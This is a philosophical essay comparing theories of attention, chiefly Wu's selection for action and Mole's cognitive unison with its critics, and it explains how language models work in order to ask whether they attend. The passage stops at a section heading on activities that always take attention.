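# Attention as Cognitive Unison and as Priority Structure, and What Each Implies for Language Models

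## What a theory of attention must explain, and what a language model is

At any moment, a person attends to only a few of the things they could see, hear or think about. Psychologists have run experiments on attention since the nineteenth century, but philosophers still disagree about what it is. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain an operation that engineers call attention. Whether these programs attend to anything in the sense that people do depends on what attention is.

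Everyday cases of attention vary widely. A guest at a noisy party follows one voice and ignores the others. The psychologist Colin Cherry studied this in the laboratory in 1953 by playing a different stream of speech into each ear and asking listeners to repeat one of them aloud. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats his experiment as a starting point for modern research. Attention can also be involuntary, as when a loud bang makes everyone turn round. Neville Moray found in 1959 that listeners repeating one stream could still notice their own name in the other. And a person can attend to a problem without looking at or listening to anything, as when they lie in the dark working out whether they can afford a house.

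According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, this variety makes a single theory hard to give. Many psychologists have stopped looking for one and study the kinds of attention separately. The philosopher Henry Taylor thinks trying to unify them may be misguided.

The American psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "every one knows what attention is". He described it as the mind taking hold of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, which involves "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". He called its opposite distraction, and described an extreme case in which the eyes rest on nothing, sounds run together, and the person dimly knows that they ought to get dressed or answer someone who has just spoken, but cannot start. Then, for no reason they can find, the state ends and they carry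 on. While it lasts, the person gets nothing done because they are hardly attending to anything, not because they are attending to the wrong thing.

Six years later the psychologist Karl Groos complained that there was no generally recognised answer to the question of what attention is. He and James can both be right, since people can easily recognise a thing without having a theory of it. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl defends James on a related point in *What attention is. The priority structure account* (2022), arguing that psychologists did not introduce "attention" as a theoretical term. If so, a theory that implies the party guest was not attending to the voice would be about something other than attention.

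### Selection for action

The party case, the bang and the sum in the dark all involve selection, but many things select without attending. The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, mentions a machine that sorts gum balls by size. The light-sensitive cells of the retina respond to some wavelengths and not to others. A theory of attention therefore has to explain which kinds of selection count as attention. For decades the usual answer came from Donald Broadbent, who argued in 1958 that the brain cannot fully process everything that reaches the senses and so must let only some of it through a bottleneck. Ulric Neisser and his collaborators challenged this view in the 1970s by training people to do two tasks that involve attention at once, with little interference between them.

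In 1987 Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, in separate papers in the same volume, proposed another reason for selecting. An agent needs to select in order to keep to one coherent course of action, whether it is moving its body or doing something mental, such as solving a puzzle. On the resulting view, called selection for action, to attend to something is to select it to guide what one does. Wu, who has done most to develop this view in philosophy, credits Allport and Neumann with the idea, but adds in *What is Attention?* that Allport himself does not identify attention with selection for action.

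Wu's argument starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. Suppose a football and a basketball lie in front of you, and you could kick either ball with either leg. Two targets and two responses make four possible actions, and you can perform only one at a time. Unless some target guides some response, you do nothing. Real situations offer more options, because each object has a colour, a texture, a position and so on, and only some of these matter to the kick. The same problem arises in thought. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to use what they remember about Germany and ignore what they remember about France. In intentional action, the agent's intention largely settles which target guides which response.

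Wu stresses that the brain's limited capacity does not create the problem. Someone who could process all the information needed for all four kicks at once would still have to select, because nobody can kick both balls with both legs at the same moment. On this view, attending is the selecting that solves the problem.

In later work, Wu relies on a weaker claim that he considers much less controversial. He claims only that selecting something to guide a response is sufficient for attending to it. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues that experimenters already rely on this condition. Cherry told listeners to repeat one stream of speech. When a listener repeated it correctly, the experimenter inferred that the listener had attended to it, and had no other way to tell where the listener's attention was. Experimenters make the same inference when people search a display for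 a red letter E or hold a list in memory for a later test. Mark Fortney, in *Unity in the Scientific Study of Intellectual Attention*, extends the condition to thinking. On this version, using information from a cognitive representation, such as an item held in memory, to guide a task is sufficient for intellectual attention.

The converse claim, that anyone who attends to something selects it for action, is harder to defend. A loud bang seems to capture people's attention before they do anything about it. Wu answers that "action" includes simple behaviour as well as intended deeds, and that a bang typically makes people orient towards it. A reader of his post raised the case of a surgical patient who is awake but paralysed by drugs, and who attends to the pain. Wu replied that the pain drives the patient's thoughts, and that thinking about it is also a response. This answer is consistent,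 but it makes "action" so broad that the word adds less and less to the theory.

### The light switch

Watzl has objected to the sufficient condition itself. In his example, you come home and switch on the light in a familiar room. You select the switch as the target of your movement, since your hand goes to it and not to the door frame. But the act may be so automatic that your attention is elsewhere, perhaps on a conversation you had at work. If that description is right, a person can select a target to guide an action without attending to it.

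Wu replies that some representation of where the switch is, from sight or memory, must be guiding the hand, and he asks why that guidance should not count as automatic attention. He thinks the person's failure to notice such attention is weak evidence that it is absent, because a lot of visual attention goes unnoticed. People move their eyes one to three times a second and are unaware of most of these movements.

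Laura Bickel's *Why the performance of habit requires attention* (2024) develops this reply. Psychologists used to sort attention by two sources, the person's intentions and the striking features of what is in front of them. Bickel draws on evidence for a third, the person's history with similar things. For instance, learning that a certain kind of target brings a large reward can draw someone's attention to such targets later. Bickel argues that habitual action depends on this sort of influence, in which past experience biases what the person selects without their noticing. Finding the switch by habit would then involve attention shaped by the many earlier times the person had reached for it.

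Wu defends his condition partly by arguing that cognitive science already accepts it, which Denis Buehler denies in *Seeing Circles*. Their dispute concerns the attentional blink, an effect in which people who have to report two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. In a 2009 experiment by Joo and colleagues, the second target was a pair of arrays of circles, and participants had to say which array had the larger average circle size. They did not miss this target. Buehler concludes that participants selected the information for their report when attention was not available. Wu replies that the experimenters wrote only of the absence of *focused* attention, and that they thought people do this task best when their attention is spread over the whole array.

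Wu's reading of that experiment fits the experimenters' own words, and the light switch does not refute him. But in both cases he keeps the condition by recognising a further kind of attention, automatic in one and distributed in the other. A person can switch on a light attentively, as in a strange house where the switch might be loose, or absent-mindedly at home, and on Wu's view they attend to the switch both times. In his 2011 discussion of driving carefully past parked cars, he attributes the difference to how coherently the driver's selections serve the intention, along with conscious attention to some of the objects. A critic may feel that the word "attention" meant this extra element in the first place.

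Two philosophers explain attention without starting from the selection of something to act on. Christopher Mole holds that attention is a way of performing a task, with no relevant cognitive resource used for anything else. He calls this cognitive unison. Watzl holds that attention is the activity of ordering one's current mental states by priority, and he calls the resulting order a priority structure.

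### The person and the person's parts

All these theories are about attention at the subject level, meaning the attention of the whole person or animal. Parts of a person also select things, and it is easy to confuse that selection with the person's attention.

Someone reaching for a glass of water intends simply to pick it up. To close the hand correctly, though, their visual system has to supply the exact width of the glass where the fingers will meet it, and the person could not state that width and has never thought about it. Wu argues that this selection is still the person's own, not just the work of a piece of the visual system. If the system's registering of the width did not amount to the person's perceiving it, something other than the person's own perception would be guiding the reach, and it would be doubtful that the person was acting on what they saw. So what a part of the person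 does can amount to the person's attending, provided it stands in the right relation to what the whole person is doing. A neuron that fires only for light from one direction also selects, but its firing alone is not anyone's attending.

Watzl makes the same distinction in *Structures of the Mind*. He says that attention orders states of the subject, such as seeing a word or worrying about tomorrow, and that processing in the subject's subsystems is different, even if one mirrors the other.

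### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every token that could come next. A token is a piece of text. A common word is usually one token, and the program splits a rare word into several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens, each of which revises every list.

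A typical layer performs two computations, one after the other. One works on each token's list separately. The other mixes information from different tokens, using weights that depend on what the model learned in training. In "the cup fell because it was too near the edge", this second computation can bring information about the cup into the list for "it". Engineers call it attention, but "attention operation" is a safer name, because the shared word doesn't show whether anything is attending, just as calling a storage chip "memory" doesn't show that a computer remembers past experiences. The operation gives some inputs more weight than others, but so do many mechanisms that nobody would say are attending. It is also part of a larger system, which might attend even if the operation does not.

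After the last layer, the program has a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If the text is "The capital of Germany is", one pass through the layers will put most of the probability on "Berlin", and the token after that takes another pass. A reply of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred passes. In ordinary use, none of this changes the numbers that training set in the model.

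In a given pass, the model can use only those fixed numbers and its context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and the tokens it has already produced, up to some maximum length. A new conversation starts with an empty context unless a person or program adds earlier material. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. This text also enters the context, so an intermediate result written in one pass is available to all later ones. The text may not be a complete record of the computation behind the answer, since much of that computation takes place inside the layers and never becomes text.

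Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. They give it a goal, such as fixing a software bug, and a set of tools. The model's output may be a request to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. The loop can go on for hours, with the model saving notes to files that it reads later. Several loops can also divide a job.

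Engineers have also borrowed the word "agent", which they use for a model in a loop of this kind. Wu's agents are subjects who act on their intentions, and a system could be an agent in the engineering sense without being one in Wu's. The subject could be the model in a single pass, the model over a whole reply, or the loop together with its tools and notes, and the same account of attention can lead to different conclusions about each.

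## Mole's argument that attention is a manner and not a process

Mole starts from the near-truism that people pay attention when, and only when, they do something attentively. He holds adverbialism about attention, the view that attention is a manner of doing things, as haste is, and not a process. Many psychologists would accept the near-truism and then look for the process that goes on whenever someone is attentive, but Mole thinks there is no such process.

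### Combustion, haste and jade

Combustion and digestion are processes, whereas haste and stealth are manners. If you know that a log is undergoing combustion, you know what is happening to it, and a chemist can explain combustion by describing what happens. But people can do sums, proofread a letter or sew on a button with or without haste, so knowing only that someone is hasty doesn't tell you what they are doing. A scientist who looked for one activity shared by hundreds of hasty people would find none. Haste is still real, and it may well explain why a button sewn on in a hurry later comes off.

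Mole (2011), in *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, distinguishes process from manner more formally. We classify events by process when we go by the properties that objects have or gain, as when the log turns to ash, and by manner when we go by the properties of the events themselves, as when the sewing is quick and careless.

Watzl, in *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, a 2011 review of Mole's book, doubts that this test can settle hard cases. When someone walks, an object (the walker) gains a property by ending up in a new place, but the movement also has properties that change as it goes on, so walking could count as either a process or a manner of moving. Watzl suspects that combustion strikes us as a process mainly because we can explain it in simpler terms, which we can't easily do for haste. He is right that the definition needs work, but Mole's main argument depends on whether a given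 process can occur without attention, which people can investigate without an exact definition of "manner".

Whether a process is hasty can depend on its circumstances, so haste is more than a kind with many realisers, meaning a kind that many different processes can each amount to. Jade does have more than one realiser, since two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade and no single chemical formula covers it. But every piece of jadeite is jade wherever you put it, and a geologist can define jade by naming the two minerals.

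Mole uses paperweights to show why some things can't be explained by describing what they consist of. A list of every material that paperweights are made of, such as glass, brass and marble, would also cover windows, doorknobs and kitchen counters. A lump of glass can be a paperweight on one desk and just a lump of glass on another, depending on how someone uses it. Mole thinks memory is different. Short-term and long-term memory probably depend on very different processes, but psychologists can explain memory well enough by describing those processes one at a time. He argues that attention is like paperweights and can't be explained this way.

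Other philosophers held similar views before Mole. In 1689, John Locke listed attention among the "modes of thinking", along with reverie and study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these modes to limping and ambling, since someone with a good theory of walking doesn't need a separate theory of ambling. F. H. Bradley argued in 1886 that there is no special activity of attention, because anything the body or mind does can count as attention if interest prompts it and we become engrossed in the result. He later changed his mind. Alan White, whose 1964 book *Attention* Mole takes as his starting point, compared attending to practising. If you hear that a friend is practising, you don't know whether she is playing the piano or tennis.

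### Binding without attention

To show that attention is a manner, Mole looks for a process that is attention on one occasion and occurs without attention on another. His main example is feature binding.

In the 1980s the psychologist Anne Treisman and her collaborators pointed out a problem that the visual system has to solve. When you look at a red tomato beside a green apple, some parts of your brain register the colours and others register the shapes, so something must match each colour with the right shape. Treisman proposed that a "window" moves around the scene and that the visual system binds together the features inside it. The person is attending to the area inside the window. Her theory suits tasks such as finding a red triangle among red squares and blue triangles, where neither colour nor shape alone picks out the target. In such a search, it is plausible that attending just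 consists in binding the features.

Patients with unilateral neglect, a condition that can follow brain damage, don't attend to things on one side of space, typically the left. But Mole cites evidence that their visual systems still bind features there. The meaning of a figure on the neglected side can affect how a patient responds to something else, and the figure has that meaning only when its parts are put together. Some patients are also subject to visual illusions on that side that depend on binding.

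Mole's argument, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

1. If attention is a cognitive process, then whenever two events involve the same cognitive processes, either both are instances of attention or neither is.
2. Some events in which feature binding occurs are instances of attention.
3. Some events in which the same feature binding occurs are not instances of attention.
4. So attention is not a cognitive process.

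According to Mole, anyone who thinks attention is a process has to accept premise 1, and with it the claim that a person can't stop attending without a change in the underlying processes. Mole finds that claim implausibly strong.

He also describes how to construct more cases like the neglect one, by taking a simple process that amounts to attention in a simple setting and imagining it in someone who is busy with something more elaborate. In one laboratory task, people have to produce random sequences of numbers. They do it well only if they keep switching strategies, because any one strategy soon produces a pattern, so switching is a sign of attention in this task. But if someone is trying to follow a single line of thought, the same switching is a sign that their attention is slipping.

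The number example is less convincing than the neglect patients. Kranti Saran points out in *Does Mole’s Argument That Cognitive Processes Fail to Suffice for Attention Fail?* (2018) that a person can attend to a task and still botch it. Someone who carries a full glass of water to the table with great care may spill it anyway. Likewise, a person who switches strategy in the middle of a calculation may be attending closely but calculating badly.

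Mole uses "cognitive process" broadly, for any process that works on information so that the person can then believe it, wonder about it, see it or take some other attitude to it. Adding seven to five in your head counts, and so does binding. Mole therefore rejects both the claim that attention is a mechanism in the brain and theories, such as Watzl's, on which attention is a process that the whole person goes through. He doesn't call the argument conclusive, partly because Treisman's theory could be wrong about binding.

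### Is binding only part of the process?

Watzl replies that binding may only ever be part of attention. If binding occurs without attention in neglect patients, the natural conclusion is that attention is a larger process to which binding contributes. Part of a process can occur without the whole, so these cases don't show that attention isn't a process.

Mole anticipates this reply. He says that if his opponents add another ingredient for every counterexample, they will end up with an enormously complicated process, although attending is sometimes quite simple. They may also save the theory only by making it trivial, since a long enough list of very specific conditions will fit anything. Watzl agrees that such a list would be worthless but denies that his side needs one. He suggests that attention could be a single process at the level of the whole person, such as selecting a target for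 action or making some experiences more central than others. No piece of low-level processing would then be enough for attention by itself, so binding without attention would be unsurprising.

Saran makes two further charges. One is that the argument is invalid, meaning that its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. Saran imagines a world with just three events. In A, a process P occurs and is attention. In B, P occurs but is not attention. In C, a different process, Q, occurs and is attention. All the attention in this world consists of cognitive processes, so Mole's conclusion is false there. Saran thinks premise 1 is still true, because A and C involve different processes and the premise therefore doesn't apply to them.

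This example doesn't work because it doesn't combine true premises with a false conclusion. Premise 1 is about every pair of events, and A and B share a process although only one of them is attention. So if attention is a cognitive process in the imagined world, premise 1 is false there. In any case, Saran then repairs the argument by stating explicitly that premise 1 rules out pairs like A and B, and accepts that the repaired version is valid.

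The other charge is that even the repaired version depends on using "the same cognitive processes" in two senses. Saran explains this with the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's example of C-fibres, nerve fibres whose firing philosophers traditionally associate with pain. If you stimulate some C-fibres in a Petri dish, nobody is in pain, because the firing is only the most noticeable part of what pain requires. The brain must also be wired so that the firing has its usual causes and effects.

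Premise 1 is plausible if "the same cognitive processes" means everything someone needs in order to attend. But a neglect patient and a person searching for a red triangle don't share all of that. They share feature binding, which is one noticeable part of it. If premise 1 instead means that sharing the noticeable part is enough, then people who think attention is a process have no reason to accept it. Saran concludes that the argument doesn't show, on either reading, that attention isn't a process. It shows only that binding suffices for attention in some surroundings and not in others.

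This is a serious objection, and the neglect case can't answer it alone, because a damaged brain differs from a healthy one in much more than what it does with the output of binding. Mole's best response is to look at what the surroundings contribute in each task. In the visual search, binding needs to serve the person's attempt to find the triangle, while the rest of their mind is not occupied with something else. In the number task, switching strategies needs to serve a different attempt, with different resources free to help. Pain is different because the wiring that C-fibres need is presumably much the same from one headache to the next. If the missing ingredient changes with every task, and its versions share only how the person's processing relates to what they are doing, it starts to look like a manner. Mole conceded in 2011 that someone could pick out attention by describing processes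 finely enough, but added that facts about manner would then determine which processes counted.

The dispute matters for other theories because several philosophers have used Mole's argument to rule out rivals to their own. Wu repeated the argument in 2014, adding that almost any neural mechanism could replace feature binding in it. Philipp Koralus, who models attending on answering a question, accepts the version about random numbers.

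### Attending as an open-ended activity

Levy, in *Is Attending a Mental Process?* (2019), objects to Mole's examples in a different way. In one example, someone is deep in thought when their visual system binds the features of a passing object, which distracts them slightly. Mole says that the binding is not attention here. Levy replies that being distracted by something is a way of attending to it, so the thinker's attention has moved, wholly or partly, from the thought to the object. The example therefore shows that the same process can accompany attention to different things, but doesn't show that it can occur without attention.

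That reply succeeds against the recipe, where Mole adds a demanding task and the original process becomes a distraction. It succeeds less well against the case of neglect patients, because nothing on the neglected side has distracted them, and if they are attending to anything, it is to something else. Levy could say that their brains are still carrying out an attentive process directed at that other thing, but binding on the neglected side still happens without attention to what is bound.

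Levy also makes a positive proposal. In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler distinguished activities from accomplishments. Building a house is an accomplishment because it has an endpoint, and a builder who stops halfway has not built a house. Pushing a cart is an activity because it could in principle go on forever, and someone who stops after a minute has still pushed a cart. That person was also pushing a cart at every moment of that minute, whereas no single minute of the builder's work amounts to building a house.

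By these tests, attending is an activity. If you are listening to crickets and the phone interrupts you, you have still listened to them. People usually listen in order to notice or understand something, but they can listen and notice nothing. Levy thinks psychologists have missed this because their experiments ask people to detect, identify or recall something, and they then look for the mechanism that does it. Binding ends when the features are together, and filtering ends when the information has got through. These are accomplishments, which in Levy's view explains why none of them turns out to be attention. Selecting also has an endpoint, and people can attend without it. A blindfolded prisoner in a silent cellar who perceives only a faint smell of eucalyptus can attend to the smell, although there is nothing else to select it from.

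The observation about experiments is a good one, but we can't use Levy's tests to decide between his view and Mole's. Hurrying, Mole's favourite example of a manner, passes all of them. It has no built-in endpoint, a person who is stopped while hurrying has still hurried, and they were hurrying at each moment until then. The tests show that attending isn't an accomplishment, but Mole never said it was.

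Levy also denies that attention could be both an activity of the person and an accomplishment of some mechanism in their brain. If the person were interrupted, he says, they would have attended but their brain would not have, which he finds bizarre. But walking is an activity made up of steps, each with an endpoint, and someone who trips in the middle of a step has still been walking. A person's attending could similarly consist of many short operations, each of which may or may not finish.

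Levy's case against Mole therefore rests mainly on two other points. He argues that some activities, such as listening, already involve attention however carelessly one does them, so the adverb adds nothing. He also suggests that attention is a genus, a broad kind of process whose species include binding, strategy switching and the rest.

### Mole's defence

In *Attention And Attentiveness*, Mole (2024) maintains against his critics that the original argument is valid, and that nobody can escape it by treating attention as a disjunction of processes, a genus with various species, or a determinable. A determinable is a general property that a thing has by having a more specific one, as a scarf is red by being scarlet or crimson.

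All three proposals imply that every case of binding is a case of attention. If attention is the disjunction "binding or switching or filtering", this follows in the same way that every piece of jadeite is jade. It also follows if attention is a genus and binding is one of its species, as every spaniel is a dog, or if binding stands to attention as scarlet stands to red, since nothing can be scarlet without being red. The neglect patients are therefore a counterexample to all three proposals, provided that their brains do bind features without attention.

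This reply works against Levy's suggestion if he counts all binding as a kind of attention. He could avoid the problem by saying that only some binding is attention, but he would then have to say which, and Mole would expect the answer to mention how the binding relates to what the person is doing. The reply doesn't affect Watzl's view, because he claimed that binding is a part of attention, not a kind of it, and a part can exist without the whole.

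Mole also says that adverbialism is best understood as a claim about the essence of attention, or what it is to attend. He traces some of the confusion to attempts to restate that claim in terms of what could happen without what. A complete record of the notes each player in an orchestra produced would settle whether they had played in unison, since any other orchestra that produced the same notes at the same times would be in unison if this one was. It doesn't follow that unison is those notes, because playing in unison is a matter of how the players' parts match. In the same way, a complete record of everything going on in someone's mind might settle whether they were attending, even if attending is a manner.

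This position is easier to defend than Mole's 2011 claim that facts about which processes are going on, at any level of description, never settle whether someone is attending. The neglect patients couldn't establish that claim, since their mental processes differ from other people's in many ways. But the newer position is harder to prove by example. Once both sides agree that all the processes together may settle whether someone is attending, a pair of cases that share one process can rule out particular candidates, such as binding, but can't show that attention is a manner, like haste, and not a process, like walking.

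### Competition and selection as manners

Adverbialism would be of limited interest to psychologists if it only ruled out ways of explaining attention. In *What is Attention? Adverbialist Theories*, Mole and the philosopher Aaron Henry argue that one of the leading scientific theories of attention is already adverbialist, whether or not its supporters realise it.

In 1995, Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed the biased competition theory, in which the things in front of a person compete for processing at many levels of the brain. The signals from each suppress the signals from the others. Other activity in the brain can bias these competitions. If you are looking for your keys, having them in mind may favour the keys over the cup beside them. Once an object is winning in one part of the brain, it gets support in others, so different systems tend to settle on the same object.

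A psychologist who wants to identify attention with a process might choose the biasing. Mole and Henry think this confuses attention with its causes. The biasing explains why the keys win the competition. Once you are attending to the keys, they stand out because the processing of them dominates, and calling a process dominant describes how it relates to competing processes without saying which process it is. On this reading, biased competition is a theory of attention as a manner of processing.

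Their reading also removes a standard objection. Critics suspect that attention itself must send the biasing signals, which would make the theory circular. But if attention is dominance, the signals can come from anywhere. Some researchers regard a network at the front and top of the brain, which helps people keep a task in mind, as a special attention circuit. Duncan and his colleagues treat it as one important source of bias among many, which fits Mole and Henry's reading better.

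Other supporters of the theory are harder to cite in support of Mole's view. In a passage that Mole quotes, John Reynolds and Desimone describe an attentional signal that comes down from higher areas and biases the competition, which sounds much more like a process. Watzl thinks that a competition running through the whole brain might be just the sort of large process that could be attention. He has also objected that many local competitions of this kind go on without attention. So adverbialists can't say that dominance in any competition is enough for attention. They have to say what must dominate, and over what. Mole's answer is cognitive unison, with no relevant resource used elsewhere.

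Selection for action can also be a theory of attention as a manner, depending on who defends it. When Wu's agent selects one of two balls to kick, the selecting is something that happens: the agent exercises a power to go one way when others were open. Mole and Henry conclude that Wu's selection is an event or process, and so can't be a manner. Saran reads Wu as compatible with adverbialism, noting that in 2014 Wu proposed combining selection for action with Mole's theory, but adding a manner to a selection doesn't turn the selection into a manner.

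Henry developed a different version in 2019. He thinks of action as something an agent keeps guiding in light of their goals, while distractions could interfere. For him, attention is the selectiveness with which they guide it. A skilled pianist plays selectively by responding to the conductor and ignoring a cough in the third row. Henry thinks it doesn't matter whether the pianist could have attended to the cough instead, whereas Wu's account requires that there be other paths to take. Selectiveness, like haste, is a feature of how the pianist plays, so this version fits adverbialism.

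### Looking for attention among the parts

If Mole's argument is sound, nobody can tell whether a system is attending by examining one of its mechanisms on its own, however thoroughly. A violinist may play the same notes whether or not the orchestra is in unison, so studying her part alone won't reveal whether it is. The absence of a particular mechanism also wouldn't show that a system can't attend, since different tasks may use different processes.

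Mole and Henry draw practical lessons for psychology from comparing attention with haste. Hasty arithmetic and hasty sewing take different lengths of time, and researchers shouldn't expect attentive colour judgement and attentive visual search to share a timescale either. Similarly, when a memory task interferes with a visual one, that doesn't have to mean that both draw on a single supply of attention. Hasty sums might well interfere with a hasty search for the car keys, but that wouldn't be a reason to look for a part of the brain that produces haste.

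Much of this survives even if the argument fails as its critics say. Saran insists that no isolated mechanism suffices for any mental state, and that we have to consider a mechanism in the context of everything else the brain is doing. Watzl thinks attention is a process of the whole subject, but he agrees with Mole that it isn't identical to any type of neural or computational mechanism. So to find out whether a machine is attending, all three would look beyond any single component, such as the weights inside a transformer, though they would disagree about what to look for in the rest of the machine.

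## Cognitive unison: the condition, divided attention and distraction

To say exactly which manner attention is, Mole defines cognitive unison for an agent, α, who is performing some task, τ. The background set of τ contains every cognitive resource that α can, with understanding, bring to bear on τ. The performance displays cognitive unison if and only if no resource in that set is occupied with activity that doesn't serve τ. Writing B for the background set, we can put this as:

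α's performance of τ displays cognitive unison ⇔ for every resource r in B, whatever r is doing serves τ.

An idle resource passes this test, since it isn't doing anything. Most of the theory's content lies in the words "task", "understanding" and "can".

### Tasks and understanding

For Mole, a task is something an agent does with some understanding of what she is doing, where that understanding guides how she does it. Examples are making a cup of tea, following a conversation and looking for the car keys. Looking at a chair is a task because what you know about looking affects how you do it. For instance, you move your head if something blocks the view. Seeing the chair is usually not a task, because you don't use any understanding of seeing to do it. Digestion isn't a task even for a physiologist who understands it thoroughly, because her understanding doesn't guide it.

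A task need not be voluntary. A sudden sound at the window can make you look towards it before you decide to. If your understanding of looking guides what your head and eyes do next, you are performing a task, and you can perform it attentively. Mole deliberately keeps the notion of a task undemanding, because babies and animals also pay attention.

Mole explains understanding by imagining two people who each prove Pythagoras's theorem in the same words and with the same diagrams. One understands the proof and the other has learned it by heart. The difference may show when someone changes the request. If you ask the second person to show that the square of the hypotenuse equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides, they may be stuck, although this is the same theorem. Someone with a little more understanding may manage that but not see how to use the theorem to find the distance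 between two points on a graph. For Mole, understanding is the capacity to reuse whatever lies behind a performance to deal with alternatives. A correct performance can't prove understanding on its own, because people might learn any performance by rote or get it right by luck.

Mole says that how many alternatives someone must be able to deal with depends on their "form of life", a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein, and therefore on how they typically interact with the world. Watzl found this unclear and wanted Mole to say more about what it is for understanding to guide a performance. The vagueness matters little for adults doing familiar things, because we know roughly what to expect of one another. It is more of a problem for an unfamiliar kind of agent, such as a language model, because there is no agreed range of alternatives it must be able to deal with.

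### The background set

A resource belongs to the background set if the agent's understanding would let her use it for the task, whether or not she is using it. The set therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and it grows as she learns. An experienced driver can use her memory of the route, her sense of what other drivers are about to do and her knowledge of how the engine should sound, while a learner can use hardly any of these.

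Mole thinks this explains why people can do familiar tasks without attention, and why they find it harder to keep their attention on a familiar task than on a new one. A familiar task has a large background set, and attending to the task requires that none of those resources be used for anything else. A beginner has only a few resources to keep on the task. Mole adds that children easily become attentive and just as easily stop. People acquire the ability to do a task inattentively by mastering it.

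The condition forbids irrelevant activity but doesn't require any particular amount of relevant activity. Mole considers the alternative of requiring some proportion of the background set to be active, and admits that the choice between them isn't obvious. One consideration in favor of Mole's condition is that you can give your attention to the scenery from a train although it demands very little of you. Another is that drivers will swerve more reliably when something unexpected appears in the road if whatever they can use for driving isn't occupied with something else. Keeping one particular hazard-detecting process running would be less reliable, because hazards vary.

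Although the condition for cognitive unison is negative, mere blankness doesn't count as attention, because attention requires a task guided by understanding. In William James's extreme case of distraction, a person dimly knows that they ought to get dressed but can't start. Very little of their mind is busy with anything, but they aren't performing a task, so there is no performance to be in unison.

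### Proofreading with a song in your head

Suppose a woman is proofreading a letter, and her background set contains five resources.

| Resource | What it is doing | Does it break unison? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed words | Reading the letter | No |
| Knowledge of spelling | Checking each word | No |
| Memory for earlier pages | Keeping track of how a name was spelled | No |
| Inner speech | Replaying a song | Yes |
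| Mental arithmetic | Nothing, as the letter contains no figures | No |

Her sense of smell isn't in the table because she couldn't use it to find misprints. She can smell coffee without any loss of unison, as long as the smell doesn't set her thinking about coffee.

The song does break her unison, because it occupies inner speech that she could be using to sound out the sentences. If the song stops and her inner speech falls silent, she is in unison again, even though she is using no additional resources on the letter. Her unused ability to do arithmetic is like a trombonist with no notes in this passage, who doesn't spoil the orchestra's unison unless he plays another tune. If she were checking the printed words of that same song, replaying it could be part of her attentiveness.

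The song may also do indirect harm. The psychologist Nilli Lavie and her collaborators found that irrelevant things capture people's attention more easily when something irrelevant already fills their working memory, the store that holds information for current use. Mole takes this to suggest that when working memory is used for something, it is especially likely to draw other resources into the same use. But he regards that as a fact about human beings, not as part of what attention is.

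The example also raises a problem that Mole calls superfluous competence. Suppose she can proofread in two ways, by sounding out the sentences or by scanning the words backwards by eye. Her inner speech is in the background set for proofreading, since she could use it. So the simple condition implies that the song makes her inattentive even while she is scanning backwards, when inner speech wouldn't help. To avoid this, Mole revises the condition for tasks that can be done in several ways. An agent performs τ attentively if there is a narrower task, υ, that she understands to be a way of performing τ, and none of the resources she could use for υ is occupied with activity that doesn't serve τ. Scanning backwards is such a task, so the song no longer prevents her from counting as attentive.

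Under this revision, every distracted worker would count as attentive if "proofreading with whatever the song leaves free" were an acceptable υ. The agent has to understand υ as a way of doing the job, which rules out descriptions we invent for her afterwards but doesn't so clearly rule out a narrow task that she knowingly settles for.

### Partial attention

People rarely do anything without a stray thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the simplest version of the theory, full attention is therefore rare and most everyday attention is, strictly speaking, partial or divided. Mole accepts this, as did the French psychologist Théodule Ribot, who in 1889 identified attention with "monoideism", the state of having a single idea.

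Koralus, in *The Erotetic Theory of Attention* (2014), objected that Mole's condition makes attention all or nothing, even though people pay more attention at some times than at others. Mole replied that year in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Philipp Koralus* by comparing his condition to the list of criteria for a job. We call candidates who meet only some of the criteria partially qualified, and nobody thinks this shows that the list is flawed. Similarly, people can fall short of unison to various degrees, and we can truly say that they are paying more or less attention.

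Koralus answered by quoting Mole's book, where cases of less than unison are "not cases of attention at all". The two statements are consistent, since a partially qualified candidate isn't qualified. But it follows that the woman with the song in her head isn't, strictly, attending to the letter, which is hard to accept if she is catching most of the misprints.

Mole doesn't offer a single scale for degrees of attention, and thinks it would be a mistake to build one into the theory. Skill is similar, in that we can ask which of two golfers is more skilled, but not whether some golfer is more skilled than some surgeon. He suggests several comparisons that might suit different contexts. Standing perfectly still has a larger background set than blinking at regular intervals, so attending to it is in one sense attending more. A gripping film keeps more of the background set busy than the view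 from a train does. Resources can also work more or less hard, and some people are easier to distract than others. But all these comparisons can apply to people who are already in unison, and they don't measure how far the proofreader is from unison when a song distracts her.

### Two tasks at once

In 1972 Allport and two colleagues found that people could repeat speech as they heard it while sight-reading piano music, without playing any worse. Mole can say that these tasks have separate background sets, so both get full attention.

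When the sets of resources overlap, both tasks can get full attention only if the shared resources are idle or do a single thing that serves both tasks. For example, a parent who is cooking supper and teaching a child to cook can watch the pan for both purposes. If the shared resources are idle, something remarkable in one task may draw them in, and the other task will then usually stop being in unison. In the remaining cases, Mole says that attention alternates between the tasks.

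Koralus finds it implausible that attention switches between the road and the conversation when someone drives while talking on the phone. Such drivers can fail to notice a pedestrian in front of them, but the road looks normal to them throughout. On some theories, normal perception requires attention. If so, we might expect switching to make their view of the road flicker. Koralus concedes that the switching could be too fast to notice.

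The objection also relies on a view of perception that Mole doesn't share. He holds that people are conscious of many things they aren't attending to, so he can say that the driver sees the road without attending to it. He still faces the simpler complaint that most people would say the driver is giving the road some attention, though not enough.

### Activities that always take attention

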